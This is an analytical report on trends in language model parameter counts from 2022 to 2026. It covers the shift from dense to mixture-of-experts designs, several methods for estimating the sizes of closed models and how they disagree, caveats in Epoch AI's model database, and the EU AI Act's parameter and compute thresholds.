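There is also no public evidence of a switch to MoE models when dense models stopped setting size records. Between PaLM in April 2022 and Mixtral in December 2023, the main large open releases were dense, and Mixtral was small. DeepSeek-V3 was apparently the first open-weight MoE chat model with more total parameters than PaLM, and it came 32 months after PaLM. By then, dense models had shrunk to 180 billion parameters and grown again to 405 billion. If sparsity had caused the halt in 2022, large sparse models should have appeared in place of larger dense ones in 2022 and 2023.

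The main objection is that closed models may have already moved to MoE in 2022. According to unconfirmed reports, GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, is an MoE model. If so, the leading developer made the move within months of PaLM.

A second test, for the open-weight developers, estimates the size of the compute-optimal dense model each could have trained with the same compute. DeepSeek-V3's budget gives 165 billion parameters, and Trinity Large's gives about 105 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the largest budget in the table with a known token count, which gives about 280 billion. Even if Kimi K3 had trained on 40 trillion tokens, the highest count in the table, its compute would correspond to a dense model of about 460 billion. If MoE models had never worked, these developers would therefore most likely have built dense models of 100 to 460 billion parameters, all smaller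 than PaLM, which set the record in 2022.

This estimate uses 20 tokens per parameter. At 4 tokens per parameter, the ratio most favourable to large models, the estimated sizes more than double, and the budgets of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 would justify a dense model larger than PaLM. The estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning. But larger models cost more to serve, so a developer would probably have stayed below the compute-optimal size.

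Sparsity is a much better explanation of what happened after 2024. Llama 3.1 405B showed that dense models could grow again, and Meta had the compute to build a larger one, but it made Behemoth an MoE model. Nvidia's largest dense model came out in June 2024, and Mistral moved its Large series from a dense model in 2024 to MoE models in 2025 and 2026. Each developer had either experience with large dense models or the budget for one. MoE models therefore replaced dense ones as the largest models about two and a half years after dense growth had stopped, and they are a likely reason that it did not start again.

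### Where dense models remain

Mistral still builds dense models. Its MoE model Large 4 needs 60% less arithmetic per token than its dense Medium 3.5 but about eight times as much memory, so a customer whose two H100s can run Medium 3.5 could not load Large 4. Cohere's dense Command A suits the same kind of customer, and most small open-weight models are dense for a similar reason. This agrees with the memory table, where dense designs are the better choice when the training budget is large and the model runs on one or two GPUs.

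Dense models may also be better at some tasks. Abnar and colleagues found that, on most tests, a model's pre-training loss predicted its score equally well whether it was sparse or dense. On reading comprehension, however, sparser models scored worse than dense ones with the same loss. They suspected that the sparse models did too little computation per token, but cautioned that their models were small. They also found that writing out reasoning before answering helped sparse models more than dense ones with similar numbers of active parameters. Most large models now do this by default, so this advantage for dense models has probably shrunk. MoE models appear to do better on tests of factual recall, because recall depends more on total than on active parameters.

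Meta kept its models dense in 2024 for simplicity, and that reason has also weakened. An MoE developer has to balance the experts, choose their size and number, and place them on chips so that tokens move as little as possible. These problems held back the early sparse models, but by 2026 several companies had published working solutions along with their weights. A dense model is still easier for a customer to adapt and to run on a small machine, but neither advantage is a reason to build one larger than PaLM. A customer with enough memory for PaLM's 540 billion parameters can also hold an MoE model of that size and run it with far less arithmetic.

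## What is known about the size of closed models, 2023 to 2026

The companies with the most compute largely stopped publishing parameter counts in 2023, so the plateau partly reflects which sizes companies disclose. Researchers have tried to estimate the sizes of closed models from their prices, their speed, and the facts and memorised texts they can reproduce.

### The end of disclosure

OpenAI gave GPT-3's parameter count in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Jakub Pachocki, then on OpenAI's technical staff, did attribute part of GPT-4's improvement to its increased size and larger training set (Fortune, 2023), but OpenAI did not say how much bigger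 the model was than its predecessor. Google withheld PaLM 2's parameter count in May 2023.

Secrecy can't explain the whole plateau. In the eleven months between PaLM and GPT-4, developers still usually published model sizes, and none announced a dense model larger than PaLM. One exception to this openness was GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training by August 2022 but whose size it did not publish. After March 2023, the lack of publicly known larger dense models is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were building.

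### The reported design of GPT-4

According to accounts that circulated in mid-2023, GPT-4 is an MoE model with about 1.8 trillion total parameters and sixteen experts, two of which process each token. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but many analysts use the 1.8 trillion figure, including Erdil, who relies on it to estimate the sizes of later models.

The reported design is plausible given Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4's training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With that much compute, a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters could have trained on only about 1.9 trillion tokens, or about one per parameter, compared with 1.4 for PaLM. If two of the sixteen experts are active for each token, each token uses at least 225 billion parameters, and the same compute is enough for up to 15 trillion tokens. This is weak support, because Epoch AI's estimate may rely on the same accounts that describe the design.

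If the accounts are right, GPT-4 had more than three times as many total parameters as PaLM but probably used fewer for each token. It would then have broken the record for total size without being a larger dense model.

### Price and speed

Outsiders can see a closed model's price per token and how fast it generates text, and both depend on the model's size. In December 2024, Erdil used price and speed to estimate the sizes of the leading closed models.

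| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | $60 | – | 1.8 trillion (reported) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | 55 at most | – |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | $10 | 100 to 150 | about 200 billion (Erdil) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | about 400 billion (Erdil) |

Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply GPT-4 and scaled-down copies of it could run on Nvidia H200 GPUs at $3 per GPU per hour. He estimated that GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second and still earn OpenAI a margin. That gives 225 billion parameters, which he rounded to 200 billion and said could easily be off by a factor of two.

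His estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 400 billion parameters, is looser, and he called it a guess. He thought a very well-optimised service might just break even running the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's price and speed. Since Anthropic probably charges well above its costs, and Sonnet hardly slows down on texts of 100,000 tokens, Sonnet should be a good deal smaller than the original GPT-4.

Both numbers depend on things outsiders can't see, such as profit margins, batch sizes and the precision of the weights. Software also matters a lot. By the square-root rule for dense models, a company that doubled its speed with better software could serve a model up to four times as large at the speed Erdil observed.

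The method also assumes that GPT-4o has the same proportions as GPT-4, because Erdil's scaled-down copies keep them. GPT-4o's total parameter count could be different if its ratio of total to active parameters is different. A dense model and an MoE model can have the same price and speed at quite different sizes.

### Factual recall

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, estimated the size of models from what they know. Li reasons that a model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem but has to store the year an obscure town was founded. A founding year between 1500 and today takes about nine bits to store, and earlier studies found that models hold roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that recalls more obscure facts should therefore have more parameters.

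Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the fifth includes one about when the town of Eliot in Maine was founded, and the hardest includes one about which country Tadekho Hill is in. He sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing size. For example, a question is in the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not.

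He then tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to their scores:

**A = α log₁₀ N + β**

A is the average score across the tiers and N is the total number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in N adds about 15.9 percentage points to A. Li estimates a closed model's size by finding the N at which the line matches the model's score. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters.

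Two of his results support the method. Recall scores at a given size barely changed between 2023 and 2026, rising by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on a set of hard science questions rose by about two points a month at a given size, so estimates based on those questions would overstate the size of newer, better-trained models. Among MoE models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall scores and active parameters explained 41%, as expected if the facts are spread across all the experts.

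The second result is weaker than it looks because the active parameter counts of the open MoE models lie mostly between 10 billion and 40 billion, too narrow a range to explain much of the variation. When each model's size was predicted from the others, the typical error was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters. Other comparisons still suggest that an MoE model with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts about as well as a dense model of that size.

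The estimates are coarse. Li's 90% interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction, so its top is about ten times its bottom. When he left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. But the method predicted 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron, which has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. The calibration includes hardly any models above 1 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, was released too late to be included.

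Refusals can also make the estimates too low, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that does not know. Each percentage point of accuracy changes the estimated size by about 16%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which implies a 22-fold difference in estimated size. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Li therefore treats his estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

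### Three estimates for GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread widely on social media. Two researchers, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran his code and published a corrected estimate of about 1.5 trillion in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Most of the difference came from how the code scored wrong answers. In the first version, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost one point. A small model that got 10 of the 200 questions in a hard tier right, got 150 wrong and refused the rest would score (10 − 150)/200, or −0.70, for that tier. Li wrote in his paper that such scores stayed negative, but his code raised them to zero.

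This floor raises the scores of small models a lot but hardly affects large ones, which guess less often. Models with under 1 billion parameters averaged about 0.05 with the floor and −0.39 without it, while models with over 500 billion averaged 0.57 with it and 0.51 without it. The floor therefore makes scores rise more slowly with size, so each extra point of accuracy implies a larger increase in parameters. A lead of ten points corresponds to a model 4.8 times as large with the floor and 2.3 times as large without it.

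Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions that they considered ambiguous or wrong. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also each have a Cape Simpson.

Removing the floor made the code match the paper but worsened the fit to the open models. The line explained 82% of the variation instead of 92%, and the 90% interval widened from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7 in either direction. A commenter on the post objected that the scoring formula is arbitrary, so there is little reason to prefer a version that predicts known sizes worse. Benjamin and Lawrence took the change as a sign that the estimates were unreliable, and did not claim that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters.

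Li replied under the post by recalculating GPT-5.5's size with different scoring rules and different sets of calibration models.

| Scoring of wrong answers | Calibrated on all open models | Calibrated on open MoE models only |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.6 trillion | 10.4 trillion |
| Half a point lost, with floor | 8.3 trillion | 8.4 trillion |
| Half a point lost, no floor | 3.1 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
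| One point lost, with floor (first version) | 8.8 trillion | 7.8 trillion |
| One point lost, no floor | 1.9 trillion | 2.6 trillion |

The first version's settings give 8.8 trillion here instead of 9.7 trillion, probably because the paper usually reported the higher-scoring of a model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes. Li conceded that he had published too early, after about four days of work done largely by AI agents, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models.

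His revised paper drops the penalty, so no score can be negative and the floor no longer matters. It also removes 89 flawed questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li's reply had given 7.6 trillion, also without the penalty, and he reports that removing the flawed questions changes individual estimates by less than 5%. Most of the drop must therefore come from other changes, such as the different set of calibration models.

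The revised rule is easier to defend because it leaves fewer choices open, but the choice of penalty still matters. The other penalties Li tested fit the open models about equally well, but their estimates range from 1.2 to 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and from 0.5 to 1.5 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. A good fit on models of known size therefore cannot show which estimate is right for larger ones.

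### Memorised text

Nikolić gave models fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. This avoided the need for questions and grading. Larger models usually complete such texts more accurately. Nearly every developer trains on them, so differences in training data should matter less than with obscure facts.

He got two lower bounds for each model and kept the higher one:

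- He fitted a curve to 19 dense open models, estimated the closed model's size from it and halved the result, because every estimate for a dense model had been within a factor of two.
- He compared the closed model with each dense open model and took the size of the largest one that it beat by a statistically significant margin.

The second bound can't go above 405 billion, because the largest dense models he had were two versions of Llama 3.1 405B retrained by another developer. The lack of larger dense open models therefore limits what outsiders can learn about closed ones.

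Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest bound, at 433 billion parameters. That is below PaLM's 540 billion, so this method does not show that any closed model is larger than PaLM, even in total parameters.

The lower bounds held for all 16 open MoE models that Nikolić tested, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has 1 trillion parameters, and its bound was 111 billion. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all had the same bound as MiMo. Nikolić interprets this as a sign that OpenAI has kept its models the same size, but the MiMo result makes that doubtful, since any of the three could have 1 trillion parameters and get the same bound. Training a model not to recite books would also make its bound too low.

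### Where the methods disagree

The table compares Li's revised estimates with Nikolić's results. Li's paper gives a score for GPT-4o, and the size in the table comes from applying his line, which relates score to size, to that score.

| Model | Factual recall (90% interval) | Memorised text, before halving | Memorised text, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1 trillion) | 866 billion | 433 billion |
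| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion (240 billion to 2.5 trillion) | 563 billion | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.3 to 3.4 trillion) | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.7 to 6.9 trillion) | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | 390 billion (120 billion to 1.2 trillion) | 139 billion | 111 billion |

None of the lower bounds contradicts Li's intervals. The two methods also give similar sizes for Anthropic's models, but they differ by a factor of 18 for GPT-4.1. Among the open MoE models, Nikolić's estimate was furthest from the true size for MiMo-V2-Pro, by a factor of five. Either Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 is much too high or something about OpenAI's training hides what the model has memorised. Li's own tests suggest that an overestimate explains at least part of the gap, because GPT-4.1 almost never refuses to answer and so gains points from lucky guesses.

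The methods can also give conflicting results on whether a product line grew. By Li's scores, Claude Haiku 4.5 looks just over a third the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Nikolić's bound rises from 35 billion to 49 billion parameters. Haiku 4.5 probably looks smaller by Li's scores because it refuses more often.

Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o is reasonably well supported. It is above Nikolić's bound and inside Li's interval, and the three approaches use different evidence. His estimate of 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to check. Li estimates about 1.1 trillion for that model's successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an interval that starts at about 350 billion.

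GPT-4 also provides a rough test of Li's method. The method estimates about 620 billion parameters from GPT-4's score of 68.6%, with an interval up to 2.0 trillion. The reported 1.8 trillion is just inside that interval, so the estimate neither confirms the reported size nor rules it out.

### Elon Musk's figures

Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, has been unusually open about parameter counts. At an investment conference in November 2025, he said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. In spring 2026 he wrote on X that the current Grok had 0.5 trillion, half as many as Anthropic's Sonnet and a tenth as many as its Opus. His comparison implies about 1 trillion for Sonnet and 5 trillion for Opus.

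Musk is an interested party, and no technical report supports his claims. He is in a position to know Grok's size but not the sizes of Anthropic's models, so his figures for Grok deserve more weight. His Grok figures are compatible with Li's estimates, which put Grok 4 at 2.0 trillion parameters (0.6 to 6.3 trillion) and Grok 4.20, probably the version Musk meant in 2026, at 689 billion (215 billion to 2.2 trillion). His figure for Opus is at the very top of Li's interval for Opus 4.6. Li's intervals are so wide that this agreement is only weak evidence for Musk's figures.

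If Musk is right about Grok, the version of spring 2026 is one-sixth the size of Grok 4. The size of a company's current product may therefore be a poor guide to the size of the largest model it has trained.

### Erdil's forecasts

Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, and he made two forecasts in the same article:

- He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more total parameters than GPT-4.
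- He gave a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

Nobody can settle the first forecast without knowing the sizes of the closed models, including GPT-4. Li estimates that Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each have 2.0 to 2.1 trillion parameters, slightly more than the 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro has 3.0 trillion. The uncertainty intervals for all four estimates extend well below 1.8 trillion. If Musk's figure of 3 trillion is correct, the two Grok models are larger than GPT-4. The open models of mid-2025 are smaller, since Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Kimi K2 has 1 trillion. The forecast was probably about right for the largest closed models and wrong for the open ones.

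The second forecast runs until 2028 and appears to be holding so far. Li's central size estimate for GPT-5.5 is 2.4 times the one for GPT-5, and Musk's planned Grok 5 would be twice the size of Grok 4. Among open models, the largest total parameter count grew about fourfold from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3.

### Whether any closed model is dense

No method shows whether a closed model is dense. Nikolić does not know which of the closed models he studies are dense, so he treats them all as possible MoE models. Li's line has nearly the same slope for dense and MoE models, which helps him estimate total size but prevents him from inferring the type from a score.

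Prices don't establish whether a closed model is dense either. If GPT-5.5 were a dense model with 4.7 trillion parameters, its weights would fill about a third of a GB200 rack's memory at 8 bits each, and each token would need 9.4 trillion FLOP. The rack could generate at most about 77,000 tokens per second. At $3 per GPU per hour, the rate Erdil assumed for older chips, a million tokens would cost about $0.80. Even at a tenth of peak speed, they would cost about $8, less than OpenAI charged for GPT-4o's output in 2024.

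Training compute is better evidence. Compute-optimal training of a dense model with 4.7 trillion parameters would take about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the estimated compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. With Grok 4's compute, a dense model of that size could train on only 18 trillion tokens, fewer than four per parameter. If GPT-5.5 is as large as Li's central estimate, it is therefore unlikely to be dense.

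The same argument doesn't work at the bottom of his interval, because a dense model with 1.5 trillion parameters would need about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly half of Grok 4's estimated compute. Grok 4 could be dense at the 3 trillion parameters Musk gave, since its estimated compute would be enough to train a dense model of that size on up to 28 trillion tokens, or about nine per parameter. A dense Grok 4 of that size would be more than five times as large as PaLM, and the plateau would then exist only among published models.

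## How to read parameter trends after the plateau

Outsiders can only estimate the sizes of the newest closed models, so most published trends in model size rely on models with documented sizes. Even with exact counts, the trend depends on which count someone plots, which models they include, and where the series starts and ends.

### Growth rates from PaLM to Kimi K3

The simplest measure of a trend compares two models:

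**yearly growth = (last size / first size)^(1/years)**

PaLM had 540 billion parameters in April 2022, and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion in total in July 2026. Total size therefore grew 5.2 times in about four and a quarter years, or about 1.47 times a year.

The same period looks very different for dense models. The largest dense release shrank by about 30% a year from PaLM to Mistral Medium 3.5, a 128-billion-parameter model released in April 2026. If the series ends in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, the decline is only 12% a year. If it ends that month with Tele-FLM-1T, which has 1,084 billion parameters but received little training at full size, the trend is growth of 36% a year.

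The table measures growth up to Kimi K3 from four different starting models. A value below 1 means that the count fell.

| Starting model | Released | Total parameters, growth per year | Active parameters, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.12× | 2.2× |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 1.20× | 1.02× |
| PaLM (dense) | April 2022 | 1.47× | 0.68× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2.5× | 1.9× |

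The inputs are fairly reliable. PaLM is dense, so its 540 billion parameters count as both total and active. Kimi announced the 2.8 trillion figure. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examined the configuration published with the weights and gives 104 billion active parameters, as do press reports. The least certain input is the size of the Switch Transformer, which sources round to either 1.5 or 1.6 trillion. Using 1.6 trillion lowers the annual growth factor for total parameters from 1.12 to 1.11.

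The starting model matters so much because the formula uses only the first and last models, and over only a few years, an unusual first model has a large effect on the result. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.5 trillion parameters but used only 1.5 billion of them for each token, so its total was very high for 2021 and its active count very low. A series that starts there shows slow growth in total size and fast growth in active size. Starting from PaLM reverses both results, because PaLM had about a third as many total parameters and 360 times as many active ones.

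The growth rate also depends on which model ends the series. According to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, the largest Chinese models before Kimi K3 were DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters each. If the series ends at DeepSeek V4 Pro, three months before Kimi K3, parameter counts grow by a factor of 1.3 a year from PaLM and by about 1% a year from the Switch Transformer. Kimi K3 is probably not an isolated case, though, since MiniMax was reportedly developing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, and another developer previewed one with 2.4 trillion three days after Kimi K3's announcement.

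A trend line fitted through many models avoids relying on just two, but its slope depends on how the models are grouped. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a single line through 129 systems from 2018 to 2022 and found that parameter counts grew about eightfold a year. But the systems above the parameter gap showed no trend when taken separately, and the line was so steep partly because a cluster of much larger models appeared in 2020.

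A single trend line can also cover two periods with very different growth rates. In Omdia's figures, reported by the Cyprus Mail, nearly all the growth since 2019 came in the first two years. Comparing only 2019 with 2026 suggests that model sizes doubled every year, but they grew much faster than that at first and much slower afterward.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best size for a dense model grows with the square root of compute, or by a factor of about 2.2 each year. Total parameters grew more slowly than that from every starting point in the table except DeepSeek-V3, and the series from DeepSeek-V3 covers only nineteen months.

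### What each count can predict

The total parameter count is a very good guide to how much memory a model's weights need, provided one knows how many bytes each weight takes. Kimi K3's 1.4 TB of weights would not fit on two eight-GPU H100 servers.

**Serving cost.** Neither the total nor the active parameter count alone shows how much an MoE model costs to run. Epoch AI's *MoE vs dense models inference* explains that an MoE model is cheaper to run than a dense model with the same total count but more expensive than one with the same active count. Its rule of thumb, for writing answers in short conversations, is that a model with eight times as many total as active parameters costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size. Llama 4 Behemoth, with about 2 trillion total and 288 billion active parameters, is close to that ratio, so it would have cost roughly as much to run as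 a dense model with a trillion parameters. The rule doesn't cover Kimi K3, whose total is 27 times its active count.

Total parameters are a fair guide to factual recall, since they explained 67% of the variation in recall scores among open MoE models in Li's tests. Li also found that recall at a given size has not improved since 2023. Benjamin and Lawrence challenged this finding, and it held when they allowed for differences between 22 vendors and between 33 model families, when they changed the scoring, and when they removed the models Li had used to sort the questions. A given parameter count therefore implies much the same recall in 2026 as in 2023, although this is weak evidence about any single model.

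A parameter count is almost no help in estimating training compute without the number of training tokens. Llama 3 70B took 7.5 times as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B, which is the same size.

**General capability.** Size is a poor guide to general capability when comparing models from different generations or developers. Llama 3.3 70B beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on three of Meta's nine tests. Benjamin and Lawrence also point out that, among models of the same size, scores on exam questions and coding improved over the same years that recall did not. Kimi claims that changes in design, data and training made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into performance. The company does not explain in its announcement how it measured efficiency. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the growth from 1 trillion to 2.8 trillion parameters accounts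 for only part of the improvement.

### Traps in model databases

Many charts of model size use Epoch AI's database, which covers more than 3,500 machine learning models of all kinds. It is free and unusually well documented. The documentation describes most of the problems below, but they are easy to miss in a chart someone else made from the data.

The first problem is missing data. Epoch AI lists a parameter count for 2,377 of 3,731 models, or 64%, and training compute for only 38%. The gaps are not random, because the leading companies stopped publishing sizes in 2023. Models that companies never reveal are missing entirely. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) argues that the largest models of any period are likely to be publicly known. That may be true of models that companies sell, but it is doubtful for a large model that a company uses only to train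 smaller ones. Less prominent new models can also take months to be added, so the most recent data on a chart is the least complete.

Dense and MoE models share one parameter column, which the documentation defines as the number of learnable parameters, meaning the total. The documentation lists no field for active parameters or for whether a model is dense. However, Epoch AI counts only the active experts when it calculates an MoE model's training compute, so combining the two columns gives wrong answers for MoE models. For Kimi K2, dividing training compute by six times the total parameter count gives 0.5 trillion training tokens instead of 15.5 trillion.

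Some parameter counts are estimates, and the confidence labels don't show which. Epoch AI's three labels stand for 90% ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. But each model gets one label for its training compute, parameters and dataset size together, based on the least certain of the three, which is usually compute. GPT-4's compute estimate, for example, relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. A model whose parameter count is known exactly can therefore be labeled "Speculative" because Epoch AI had to guess its compute.

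The growth rate is very uncertain when the model at one end of a series has only an estimated size. For example, Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, which would mean growth of about 1.7 times a year in the roughly four years since PaLM. Across his 90% interval for that estimate, the rate ranges from 1.3 to 2.3 times a year.

When little else is known about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. Using those estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute would be circular, so Epoch AI warns users to exclude them from such analyses and records the estimation method in a separate field.

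Finally, a chart of frontier models can leave out models with very many parameters, because Epoch AI defines "frontier" by training compute. A model counts if it was among the largest by compute when it came out. The page that defines the database's fields sets the cutoff at the top five, while *Data on AI Models* (2025) sets it at the top ten. The top-five rule would exclude Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, because GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 had all probably used more compute before it. The rule might also exclude Kimi K3. Even if Kimi K3 trained on 40 trillion tokens, its pre-training would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than Llama 3.1 405B took two years earlier, though reinforcement learning could have added a lot.

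The definition of a "notable" model varies in a similar way. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it has over 5,000 citations, but the threshold is 1,000 on the database's main page, *AI models*, and in the 2022 study of the parameter gap. A model can also qualify through wide use, a benchmark record, historical importance or the judgement of Epoch AI's staff. Training cost can qualify a model too, if it exceeds $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater, so this threshold rises as the largest runs get more expensive.

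These rules matter most for smaller models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, and it classed only 156 of them as notable. A chart of notable models can therefore show the size of the largest models fairly well, but it is a poor sample for estimating the size of a typical model.

### A billion parameters in the EU AI Act

The choice between parameters and compute also affects which models the law covers. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under Recital 98, in the Act's explanatory preamble, having at least a billion parameters and being trained on a large amount of data is a sign of such a model.

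The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, turn this into a test based on training compute. A model meets the test if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. The test is only indicative, so a model that does one narrow job, such as increasing the resolution of images, is not general-purpose however much compute was used to train it.

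The Commission linked the two criteria by treating 10²³ FLOP as roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. It based this on eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Training each one took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, so at least one of the eight used less than 10²³ FLOP.

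That link holds only for small models trained for a very long time. By the 6ND formula, a language model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, more than Kimi K2 was trained on. Compute-optimal training for a model of that size would use about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the threshold. A compute-optimal model trained with 10²³ FLOP would have about 29 billion parameters.

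The two criteria can therefore give different results for real models. Meta's LLaMA-13B has thirteen times the recital's parameter count, but it took only about 8 × 10²² FLOP to train and would fall just short of the compute test. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B would pass easily, at about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, because Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens.

Compute is probably the better measure for this purpose. It reflects how much training a model received, and it avoids having to choose between total and active parameters. Its main drawback is that it is harder to check. Anyone can count the parameters in a published set of weights, but the figure for training compute has to come from the developer or from an estimate.

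The Act also uses compute to define its stricter category of models that pose "systemic risks", with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B is well above it. Kimi K2 has more than twice as many total parameters, but its pre-training took less than a third of the threshold.
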